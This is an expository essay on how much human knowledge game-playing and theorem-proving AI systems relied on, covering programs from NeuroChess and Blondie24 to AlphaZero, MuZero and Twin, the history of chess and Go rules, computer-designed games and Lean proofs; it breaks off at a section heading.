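Silver and colleagues report that the network in Sebastian Thrun's 1995 program NeuroChess received 175 handcrafted features and learned to predict the result of the game and the values of those features two moves later. Even with this expert help, it won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program, when the search went two plies deep (a ply is one move by one side).

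Don Beal and Martin Smith supplied much less. Their programs learned the values of the pieces in chess, and later in shogi, through self-play, starting from random numbers. Chess books teach beginners such values, for example that a queen is worth about nine pawns. Beal and Smith still contributed the idea that each type of piece has a value worth learning, which is substantial chess knowledge.

KnightCap learned faster, but it started with chess knowledge and trained against opponents other than itself. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report in *KnightCap* that the program rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150, about human master level, in 308 games over three days on an internet chess server. They gave online play, rather than self-play, as the main reason. Silver and colleagues instead describe the training opponent as a strong computer program. They add that KnightCap started with piece values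 set by hand, and that its network used a table of which pieces attack or defend each square.

### Blondie24 and the claim to need no human expertise

*Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 2001) made the boldest claim of the series, again about checkers. It presented the program better known as Blondie24. HPCwire (2000) had already reported that the program knew only the rules "and a few basics" and taught itself without help from its programmers.

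Chellapilla and Fogel used artificial evolution, starting with 15 networks with random weights. Each network produced one slightly altered copy, and each of the resulting 30 then played five games as red against randomly chosen opponents, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. The best 15 survived to the next generation. The networks received no information about which moves had been good. After 840 generations, which took six months and about 126,000 games, the researchers played the best network's moves in 165 online games against people. Its rating was about 2046, which put it in the expert class and above 99.61% of the site's rated players.

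The input was a list of 32 numbers, one for each playable square, with positive numbers for the player's own pieces and negative ones for the opponent's. The list didn't show which squares were next to each other, so Chellapilla and Fogel built that information into the network. Each of the 91 nodes in the first layer took input from one square block of the board, from the 36 blocks of 3 by 3 up to the whole board. The value of a king could evolve, but only between one and three times that of an ordinary piece. The program also had a conventional search of four plies in training and usually eight against people, which went deeper when a capture was forced.

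The most contentious ingredient was the piece count, the sum of the 32 inputs, which went directly to the output node. Chellapilla and Fogel compared the program's situation to that of a person who is told the piece count but not whether a higher count is good, bad or irrelevant. Their own figures suggest that the program had more help than this, because the piece count entered with a fixed, positive weight. The network had 5,046 adjustable weights and biases (constants added at each node). The connections from the board to the 91 blocks account for 854 of these, and the remaining connections and the biases account for the other 4,192, which leaves none for the piece count. Evolution could have worked against the preference for a higher count through the rest of the network, but it didn't have to discover that preference. Chellapilla and Fogel observed that the best networks in the first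 generation relied on the piece count plus small random weights.

To find out whether the network had learned anything else, they matched it against a player that used only the piece count and a search. Each match had 14 games:

| Condition | Network wins | Piece-count wins | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search eight plies | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Both search for two minutes | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The network was clearly better when both players searched to the same depth, and Chellapilla and Fogel estimated its advantage at 400 rating points. With equal time, the simpler player could search further ahead, and the result was less certain. By their test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. In each match, only two games reached a natural end, and Blitz98, a strong checkers program with a database of solved endgames, played out the other 12. The evidence still suggests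 that the network had learned something about where pieces should stand.

Al-Khateeb (2011), in *Investigating evolutionary checkers by incorporating individual and social learning*, tested programs based on Blondie24 and found that the piece count and the search depth both significantly affected how well they learned. Blondie24 had the piece count from the start, so this result weakens the headline claim of the Blondie24 paper. It doesn't refute the more careful claim in that paper's abstract, that the program used no features that would *normally require* human expertise, because any beginner could suggest counting pieces.

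### Which hand-made parts survived into AlphaZero

In the following years, programs achieved strong results by learning weights for good features. Silver and colleagues describe Meep, a 2009 chess program that David Silver helped develop. It started with random weights, trained by self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. That training used no human games, but the program's features were handcrafted.

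Matthew Lai, who later worked on AlphaZero, claimed "automatic feature extraction" for his chess program in his master's thesis, *Giraffe* (2015). Giraffe learned by self-play and reached the level of an International Master on an ordinary computer. Its network built its own features, but from inputs that included how far pieces could move and the lowest-valued attacker and defender of each square. The rules of chess determine which pieces attack a square, but identifying the lowest-valued one also requires a ranking of the pieces, and a person had to judge that this information would be useful.

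AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without piece values, attack maps or measures of king safety. Its developers also replaced alpha-beta search, which the earlier chess programs had used. Alpha-beta search assumes that each side will choose its best move and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Silver and colleagues explain that it can carry a network's largest error back to the decision, whereas AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel out. This may help explain why hand-made features lasted so long in chess. They were quick to compute, and neural networks had been too slow to compete. Thrun's program ran about a hundred times slower than the leading engines of its day. Giraffe narrowed the gap to less than a factor of ten. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it chose them much more selectively.

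AlphaZero still has other parts that people supplied to earlier programs. It looks ahead with exact rules, as Samuel's program did, and its input separates the two sides' pieces. Its convolutional layers, like Blondie24's 91 blocks, give the network the geometry of the board. AlphaZero could drop the fixed piece count because it could learn from the results of games instead, though this took 44 million games of chess.

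Hand-made features can be useful even when a program can learn without them. Silver and colleagues thought some of the conventional techniques they had left out would probably make AlphaZero stronger. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found that better input features improved an AlphaZero-style chess program more than switching to a transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

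## Whether learning the rules removes dependence on them

AlphaZero looked ahead using an exact copy of the rules, which DeepMind removed from the search in MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". The headline of DeepMind's later announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), shortened this to "without rules". The paper's phrase fairly describes MuZero's lookahead, but the headline is misleading about training, because MuZero learned only from games played in a program that enforced the rules.

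### How MuZero looks ahead

MuZero's search has no simulator to work out the position after each imagined move, so it uses three functions, all of them neural networks that train together:

1. The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).
2. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
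3. The prediction function *f* estimates the move probabilities and the value of a hidden state: *p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ).

To choose a move in chess, MuZero applies *h* once, to the real position. To consider a knight move and a reply, it applies *g* to the hidden state and the knight move, then to the result and the reply. The function *f* estimates how good the outcome is. The program never works out where the pieces would stand. Monte Carlo tree search makes 800 passes down the tree this way, choosing between branches with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero.

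For training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies *h* to the starting position, and feeds *g* the next five actions that the players really took. At the start and after each action, it compares its predictions with the record:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + move-probability error) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

As in AlphaGo Zero, the network learns to match the search's move probabilities and, in board games, the final result. The loss for board games has no reward term, because nobody scores before the end. Nothing in the loss encourages a hidden state to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the agent is free to invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

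### What replaced the rules, and what stayed

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules in three places, and MuZero replaced each of them:

| Use of the rules in AlphaZero's search | Replacement in MuZero |
|---|---|
| Computing the position after an imagined move | The dynamics function predicts a hidden state |
| Removing illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The program removes them only at the root, which is the real position |
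| Stopping when the game is over | The search can run past the end, where the network should keep predicting the final result |

MuZero still depends on the rules to learn which moves are legal. At the root of its search, the program can query the environment (the software that runs the game) for the legal moves, and it excludes the rest. Illegal moves therefore never occur in MuZero's games, and the search probabilities it trains on are always zero for them. The network soon learns to avoid illegal moves, but from examples that the rules have already filtered.

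Game endings work in a similar way. During training, the program treats a finished game as a state that no action can change, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. But the environment determined when each training game had finished and who had won.

AlphaZero needs the rules in each of the 800 simulations it runs per move, whereas MuZero needs them only once per move, when it plays. The environment still lists the legal moves, updates the board and provides the reward at the end of the game.

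People also designed the encodings. MuZero describes a chess move with eight planes, one of which shows whether the destination is on the board, because the list of possible moves includes some that would leave it. For chess, DeepMind extended the network's input history from 8 positions to 100, "to allow correct prediction of draws". This number fits the fifty-move draw rule, since fifty moves by each side produce 100 positions, and someone who didn't know the rule would have had little reason to choose 100. MuZero also kept AlphaZero's settings for exploration noise, which depend on the typical number of legal moves.

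MuZero's designers deliberately left out one piece of knowledge. The search formula works best with values between 0 and 1, but some Atari games have scores in the hundreds of thousands. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind could have supplied the maximum score for each game, but they rejected this as prior knowledge. MuZero instead rescales values using the lowest and highest found so far in the current search.

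### How well it played

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network for each evaluation. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari games, giving it the last 32 screen images, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The previous best system, R2D2, which does not plan, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored zero points, while the human tester scored 4,753.

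The best test of the learned rules is a comparison of thinking times in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained MuZero and AlphaZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. A longer search looks further ahead, so errors in a learned model should weaken play. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect simulator. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

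### What the learned model contains

Good play doesn't require a faithful copy of the rules. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero models on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. To inspect the hidden states, they added a decoder to each model, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen.

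In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. They were worse in Atari, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often vanished. They were also worse for positions from early in training, which no longer came up in the finished model's games. These tests may overstate how much information MuZero's hidden states keep about the board, because the decoder was trained together with the rest of the model, which favored hidden states that kept this information. DeepMind's MuZero was trained without a decoder.

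The decoder also showed how the model represents positions reached by illegal moves. One Gomoku search included a stone placed on an occupied point and several moves after Black had already won. The decoded images of these impossible positions were blurry. In one, White also completed five in a row after Black's win, but the model's estimate still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The model had apparently learned that the result doesn't change once a game is decided, which is enough for choosing moves even if it doesn't represent the board clearly.

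Guei and colleagues think that MuZero tolerates its errors because its search averages many estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a single estimate. This tolerance has limits, since larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

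In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate the learned model was away from familiar play. They trained agents on Breakout and two simple control problems, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander. From each sampled position, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total for every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole). The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control problems, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better strategies that the same agent adopted later.

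Jinke He and colleagues removed the move probabilities of MuZero's network from the search, so that it explored all actions evenly, and replaced the network's value estimates with random playouts inside the learned model. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the real simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the move probabilities normally protect MuZero by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

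A simulator that applies a game's rules is equally reliable for good and foolish moves, whereas MuZero's model is most reliable for the kind of play that produced its training data. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that these agents learned the rules, although MuZero learned enough about Go to search without a simulator. He et al. didn't test board games, where the learned models seem to be better.

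### Inferring the rules of unfamiliar games

MuZero needs a very large number of games to learn its model. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 instead study whether an agent can work out the rules of a new game within a few dozen moves, as people often do. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) calls this world model induction, meaning that the agent infers and revises a model of its environment from limited interaction.

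In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that writes a game's rules as a Python program. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games in which the player isn't given the rules or the goal. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drafts a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and the action. Before each real move, the program must correctly reproduce every move so far. The system then uses the program to search for a route to the goal, follows that route in the game, and stops to repair the program as soon as a prediction fails.

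By their own account, Twin scored 93.3 out of 100. The same language model scored 61.1 with ordinary coding tools and 7.8 when it played directly. The predictions show the same weakness as MuZero's, but it is milder:

| Combination of screen and action | Next screen predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Already met in the game | 94.8% |
| Met for the first time | 79.0% |
| Never tried from that screen | 70.1% |

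The last figure comes from a separate test of the finished programs and varies from 9.9% to 98.8% between games. Working out the goal was harder than working out the rules, because every action gives some evidence about the rules but only completing a level confirms the goal. Twin's first guess at the goal was still right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed. Skoutnev and colleagues had helped by programming it to look for signs of progress, such as a colour disappearing from the screen.

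Twin is not an example of data-free training, because GPT-5.6 Sol learned from human text and code. This is probably why it needs so few moves. MuZero, which trained without human data, needed far more experience. The games came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their rules, but it could have learned a great deal about how games usually work.

The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) relies on a different kind of human contribution. It expresses every theory about a game in VGDL, a language for describing video games that has ready-made object types such as "missile", and it can't arrive at a rule that VGDL can't express. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) goes further by giving a language model the rules in plain English, along with records of play, to turn into code. The resulting program may look much like one of Twin's, although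 in this case the model was given the rules.

A program can pass its tests and still lack a rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that when language models write programs in this way, accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee a model good enough to play with. Random play may hardly ever trigger a rule that decides games between good players.

### A different route from the same source

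The case against "without rules" is that people wrote the code that determines what happens in MuZero's training environment. Each training example records a position, an action and what the environment did next, so any regularity MuZero finds in how pieces move comes from that code. If a programmer changed the chess environment so that pawns could retreat, MuZero's model would predict retreating pawns after retraining, without any change to the search. AlphaZero would get the same information directly from the edited simulator.

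*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) presents 56 small worlds with hidden rules. For each world, the designer states the rules in a note of at most 300 characters. An agent can read the note or discover the rules over many moves, but either way the rules come from the designer.

Whether an agent reads the rules or infers them from play can still make a practical difference. *Gym-V* (2026) compares agents that received written rules with agents that saw only their last three or five turns. In the number puzzle 2048 and in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice, the recent turns were almost as useful as the rules. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes and can't pull them back, agents with the rules still had an advantage. Written rules can help a player avoid mistakes it would otherwise have to make and learn from.

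When an AI system learns the rules from its environment, its designers also don't have to know them. DeepMind's researchers didn't need to work out how the ghosts move in Ms. Pacman for MuZero to learn a model of the game. The game's programmers had done that decades earlier, and the researchers only had to run the game. Because designers have to supply less, the method could extend to problems they don't understand.

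### A learner with only raw sensor data

The argument about sources depends on people having written the environment, and people did not write the laws of physics. A robot could receive only camera images, joint angles and forces from its own body, and learn to predict what follows each movement. What it learned about falling objects would come from nature, so learning the rules would remove the dependence on people for their content. Using a programmed simulator of the same robot would not, because people would have written the simulator's rules.

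People would still choose the sensors, the motors, the reward, and when each attempt begins and ends. These choices determine what the robot can detect. For example, a camera that takes one picture a second will miss most of a fall, but choosing that camera doesn't give the robot the speed at which things fall. The location matters too. Many of the regularities in a kitchen, such as taps that turn and drawers that slide, exist because people designed these objects for human hands. There would be far fewer regularities of this kind on the seabed.

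Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero only in games and present real-world problems without a perfect simulator as a future use, so it is still unclear how well it would work on them. Its dynamics function also predicts a single outcome for each action, with no allowance for chance. Twin would need changes too, because it accepts a program only if every predicted screen is exactly right. Skoutnev and colleagues point out that continuous observations would require an approximate comparison instead, and someone would have to set the tolerance.

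## Game rules as products of human culture

MuZero learned how chess pieces move from a program that enforced the rules. The programmers had taken those rules from players, who had been changing them for centuries. If people adopted a rule because it made games quicker or more exciting, the rule is evidence of what they enjoyed and how much patience they had. To learn about people from the rules, a system would have to work out which ones were adopted for such reasons, which is hard even for someone who knows the history.

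### How the rules of chess and Go changed

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) outlines the history of chess before testing new versions of the game. Chess probably began in India in the sixth century and reached Europe through Persia and the Muslim world. Medieval Europeans still played something close to shatranj, an early Persian form in which the queen and bishop could move much less freely. There was no castling, but the king could make a special leap as its first move. In shatranj a player also won by stalemate, which leaves the opponent with no legal move but not in check, whereas stalemate is now a draw. Modern chess dates from the fifteenth century.

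Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links these changes to a greater emphasis on keeping the result in doubt, which makes a game more entertaining. This would explain the stronger queen and bishop, but it is a modern interpretation, not a record of what fifteenth-century players wanted. The purpose of castling is also an inference. Players usually castle before they attack, so the move probably appealed to people who wanted to get the king out of danger quickly and start attacking.

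The fifty-move rule, whose count restarts after every capture or pawn move, and the repetition rule both end chess games that are not progressing. The obvious reason for them is that human patience is limited, but a computer that plays itself millions of times also needs its games to end, so the number fifty looks more like a human choice than the rule itself does.

Restarting the count after pawn moves works only because another rule makes pawns move forward, which limits each pawn to six moves at most. When Tomašev and colleagues tried versions of chess in which pawns could move backward or sideways, they also had to change the fifty-move rule, because otherwise pawns could keep restarting the count and a game might never finish.

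In Go, Black has the advantage of moving first, so White can be given a fixed number of points, called komi, to compensate. In *The game of Go*, Tromp and Taylor describe komi as an option for games between equals and note that a fraction such as 5.5 prevents ties. Komi has gone up over time. In *The Rules of Go*, the American Go Association lists a memorandum on an increase that various Go organisations had adopted, probably because Black was still winning too often.

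| Rule | Human limit or taste it probably served | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger queen and bishop | Enjoyment of uncertain results | Inferred by modern researchers |
| Castling | Wish to secure the king before attacking | Inferred from how players use it |
| Fifty moves and repetition | Limited time and patience | Inferred, though the effect is clear |
| Komi | Fairness between equal players, and dislike of ties | Documented, but the reason for the increase is inferred |

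Komi is unusual because it is a measurement as well as a rule. Perfect play would reveal the fair value, but nobody can compute perfect play on a 19-by-19 board, so Go organisations presumably relied on the results of games between people. If so, a summary of human data entered AlphaGo Zero's training through the rules, though it is only a single number that mostly describes the value of the first move.

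### Scoring Go without an agreement

Go players normally stop before capturing everything they could. They agree which stones are "dead", meaning their owner couldn't save them, and remove them before counting. Experienced players rarely argue about this, but agreeing requires them to understand the position in much the same way.

Tromp and Taylor wrote a set of ten rules in 1996 that needs no such agreement. The game ends after two consecutive passes. A player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that "reach" only her colour, meaning that no path of adjacent empty points leads from them to an enemy stone.

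Suppose White has walled off 20 points in a corner, and one hopeless black stone sits inside. People would agree that the stone is dead, remove it and give White all 20 points. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, if the stone is still there when the game ends, the 19 empty points count for neither player because they reach both colours, and Black gets one point for the stone. This leaves White 21 points worse off relative to Black than if the stone had been removed.

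White can avoid this by capturing the stone before passing. Under Chinese-style area scoring, White loses no points by doing so, because a white stone in White's area is worth as much as an empty point. Under Japanese-style territory scoring, stones on the board don't count, so White loses a point for each move made to capture the stone while Black passes. Agreement therefore matters more under Japanese-style scoring.

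AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor scoring during self-play and inside its search. Silver and colleagues explain that Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders. Games must have stopped this way constantly early in training, when the program chose moves and passes almost at random. For tournaments and evaluation games, they switched to Chinese rules. The two systems generally give the same result once the players have captured all the dead stones, so the switch probably made little difference to a program that had learned to finish its games.

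DeepMind had therefore removed the part of Go that relies most on shared human understanding, so AlphaGo Zero never had to predict whether an opponent would accept that a group was dead. Taylor made a similar distinction, arguing that the ten rules are what a computer or a game theorist needs to know, and that the comments attached to them exist for players' "convenience, impatience, and a desire (usually) to play with physical equipment". Some official rules are designed around the equipment. Ing Chang-ki, a philanthropist in Taipei, devised a set that requires each player to have exactly 180 stones, and manufactured equipment that made this possible.

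Tromp and Taylor's rules still reflect their own preferences. They simplified the New Zealand rules, partly because Taylor worried that puzzling rules about dead stones drove beginners away. He also slightly preferred to let players capture their own stones, because he thought more options allow more skill. Programmers often use a version that forbids self-capture, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*.

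### Chess with different rules

Self-play can give some idea of how chess would have developed if players had chosen other rules. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants that each changed one main rule. They used the same settings and one million training steps for each, then had each program play itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move.

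One of their measurements bears directly on what counts as human knowledge. To estimate what the pieces were worth, they fitted a simple formula to the results of the faster games:

predicted result = tanh(*w*₀ + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅)

Each *d* is the difference between the two players' numbers of one type of piece, each *w* is a weight, and the tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing the weights by the weight for pawns gives familiar piece values:

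| Game | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate wins | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo (pawns may always move two squares) | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

AlphaZero's piece values for ordinary chess are close to those in many chess books, which give 3 for knights and bishops, 5 for rooks and 9 for queens. AlphaZero had no access to those books, and when the rules made pawns more mobile, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns. The resemblance between AlphaZero's chess and human chess is therefore weak evidence that it absorbed anything about people, because both learned from the same rules, which largely determine what each piece is worth.

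The choice of variants reveals more about people, and the motives behind it are documented. Tomašev and colleagues were responding to the many draws in professional chess and to players' growing reliance on openings prepared at home with computers. Kramnik had publicly championed chess without castling, and at the first tournament under that rule, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. AlphaZero's games had the fewest draws in the two variants with faster pawns, in chess without castling, and in chess where stalemate wins.

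These four also gave White the largest advantage. With torpedo pawns, White scored 56.8% at one second per move, compared with 51.8% in ordinary chess. Limiting pawns to one square per move had the opposite effect. The researchers estimated that this rule allowed about 30,000 times as many plausible openings as ordinary chess, but it was also among the variants with the most draws. Rule designers have to choose between such qualities, and a different audience might have chosen differently.

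The old rule that counted stalemate as a win produced one of the most decisive variants, but it matters less than that suggests. Kramnik judged that it mainly affects certain endgames, because the weaker side can almost always defend without relying on stalemate. In AlphaZero's games, 37.2% of wins came by stalemate, but the program often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

AlphaZero learned all nine variants without new settings, so its success at chess didn't depend on the exact rules players had settled on. It could still depend on qualities the variants share with chess. Tomašev and colleagues kept the board and pieces, and wanted to preserve the game's symmetry and aesthetic appeal.

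### Yavalath and the measurement of a good game

Cameron Browne, then a researcher at Imperial College London, let a computer make much larger changes. *Evolutionary Game Design* describes Browne's program Ludi, which represents each game as a tree of rules. In 2007 it produced new games by swapping branches between existing trees and altering them at random. AI players then tested the new games. From 79 source games, Ludi produced 1,389 valid new ones, but only 19 of these were playable.

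The best known is Yavalath. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making a line of four, but loses by making a line of three first. If White has two adjacent pieces, a gap and then a third piece in the same line, Black has to fill the gap or White will complete a line of four. White can win by making this threat where filling the gap gives Black a line of three.

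A Spanish company published Yavalath in 2009, and users of BoardGameGeek, a large board-game website, ranked it 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games. Its publisher reported that new players were surprised to learn that a computer had designed it, because they expected such a game to be more complicated.

Ludi, the program that wrote the rules of Yavalath, scored playable games on functional and aesthetic criteria that Browne had previously correlated with ratings from human players. The test players ranked Yavalath second, and Ludi ranked it fourth. Even a system that learned Yavalath entirely by self-play would be playing a game that human ratings had helped to select.

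A rule that fixes a technical problem can easily be mistaken for a human preference. Go needs a rule against repeating positions because, on a square grid, two players could otherwise capture and recapture forever. Ludi's other published game, Ndengrod, also involves surrounding and capturing stones, but it uses hexagons and works well without such a rule. Browne discovered the geometric reason only afterwards. Go's rule against repetition therefore follows from the square grid, and we can infer little from it about Go players except that they chose that grid.

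Browne later led the project behind Ludii, a successor to Ludi that covers historical board games. Archaeologists often find a board and pieces without complete rules. Researchers can use Ludii to test possible rules with AI players and discard those that make a bad game. This method works only if ancient players wanted roughly what modern players want.

### Video games and the look of objects

A chess knight could be a lump of wood without changing the game, but video game designers usually draw objects to suggest what they do. Someone who has never played a video game therefore already knows part of how it works, such as that ladders are for climbing and flames are dangerous.

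Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. They built a game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They redrew it in several ways without changing the layout, rules or shortest solution. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible.

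| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
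| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these cues removed | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

Nearly everyone who played the original game got the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The last version was so unpleasant that many people gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

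For comparison, the researchers trained a reinforcement learner that received extra reward for curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they were for did not significantly affect the program's performance. In a preliminary test with this smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the original pictures and 6,500 with new ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either set.

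One change did affect the learner, which took nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards treating similar patterns alike. The comparison with people has weaknesses, since the learner played a smaller game and the averages cover only five successful training runs. A modest effect of the other cues could have been missed. But the difference from people is so large that the main result is probably right.

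The pictures in a video game thus carry a lot of human knowledge that an untrained program can't use. Only a player who knows about keys can tell from a drawing of one that it opens something. The program can learn that touching the key makes a reward possible, but it would learn the same thing if the key were drawn as a purple square. It can, however, use the designers' habit of drawing the same kind of object the same way. That habit reflects a regularity of the natural world as much as human culture.

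Human expectations can also hurt performance. In another game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Random rules instead of inherited ones

A system might learn something about people from inherited rules, or it might learn only the game, and only someone who already knows people would see the traces of human taste in the rules. Training one copy of a system on many inherited games and another on many randomly generated ones could help show which is true. Neither Browne nor Tomašev and colleagues did this. Ludi recombined existing games, and the chess variants were small changes that people had chosen.

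Random rules would probably produce mostly broken games. Fewer than 2% of Ludi's valid games were playable, even though it started from games that already worked. A system trained mostly on broken games would do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with people. The experimenters would need to filter the random games without asking whether people like them. They could require that games end, that either side can win, and that stronger programs usually beat weaker ones. *Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty*, on Ludii's website, offers a measure of a game's uncertainty that could also help. The measure uses differences in strength between AI players instead of data from human players. Such filters would still be design input, as in any generated training world.

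The two sets of games should also match in board size, number of legal moves and typical length. Both systems could then learn new games of each kind. If the first system learned new inherited games faster, this would show that inherited games share something beyond the matched features, but that could be pure task knowledge. Testing for knowledge of people would require a second experiment. The experimenters could give both systems the same small set of human ratings and have them predict which of two unfamiliar games players would prefer. An advantage for the system trained on inherited games would suggest that it had learned something about human taste from their rules.

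AlphaZero would be a poor subject for this test because each copy learned a single game. Someone who compares chess with shatranj can see that players came to prefer a stronger queen, but a program trained only on modern chess can't make that comparison.

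## Formal languages, proof libraries and the choice of what to prove

People wrote the language in which a system learns to prove theorems, the definitions it uses and, for nearly every system so far, the list of statements to prove. Its training therefore reflects human choices, even though mathematics seems to leave less room for them than chess does. People could have given chess other rules, and at times they did, but whether 0 + *n* equals *n* doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

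### One theorem in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, describes the usual routine. A user imports definitions and theorems from a library, writes a statement in the formal language, and writes a proof with the help of tactics. The program checks the proof, and other people can then use the theorem in their own work. Here is a short theorem in Lean, a widely used proof assistant:

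```
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line names the theorem and states it for every natural number *n*. The proof then uses three tactics, which are small programs that change what is left to prove. The tactic *induction* splits the task into proving the statement for 0 and proving it for *k* + 1 on the assumption (*ih*) that it holds for *k*. *rfl* proves the first part, because Lean computes both sides to the same value. In the second part, *rw* regroups 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1 and then uses the assumption to replace 0 + *k* with *k*. Both sides are now *k* + 1, which completes the proof.

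An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, and a definition introduces a new term using existing ones. Lean defines addition by two equations, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*k* + 1) = (*n* + *k*) + 1. In Lean, *n* + 0 = *n* therefore holds by definition, whereas 0 + *n* = *n* needs a proof by induction. HOL Light, another proof assistant, defines addition by recursion on the first number instead of the second, so there *x* + 0 = *x* needs induction. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) uses it as its example of a proof. Both systems arrive at the same facts about addition, but the people who wrote the definitions decided which facts follow directly from them and which need induction.

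People also chose the logic that each proof assistant uses. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025) lists eight proof assistants whose libraries exceed a million lines, and they don't all have the same foundation. Mizar, for example, is based on set theory and Lean on type theory, in which proving a statement means constructing an object of a matching type.

The name *zero_add* is also a human choice, as is the decision to keep a theorem such as *Nat.add_assoc* for later use. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly two million lines of formalised mathematics, according to Lean's website. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. The page is undated, but the count probably comes from late 2025 or after. In *Evolving of Mathlib* (November 2025), Zhang reported hearing of more than 200,000 theorems, having earlier seen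 a figure of around 130,000.

### Human theorems without human proofs

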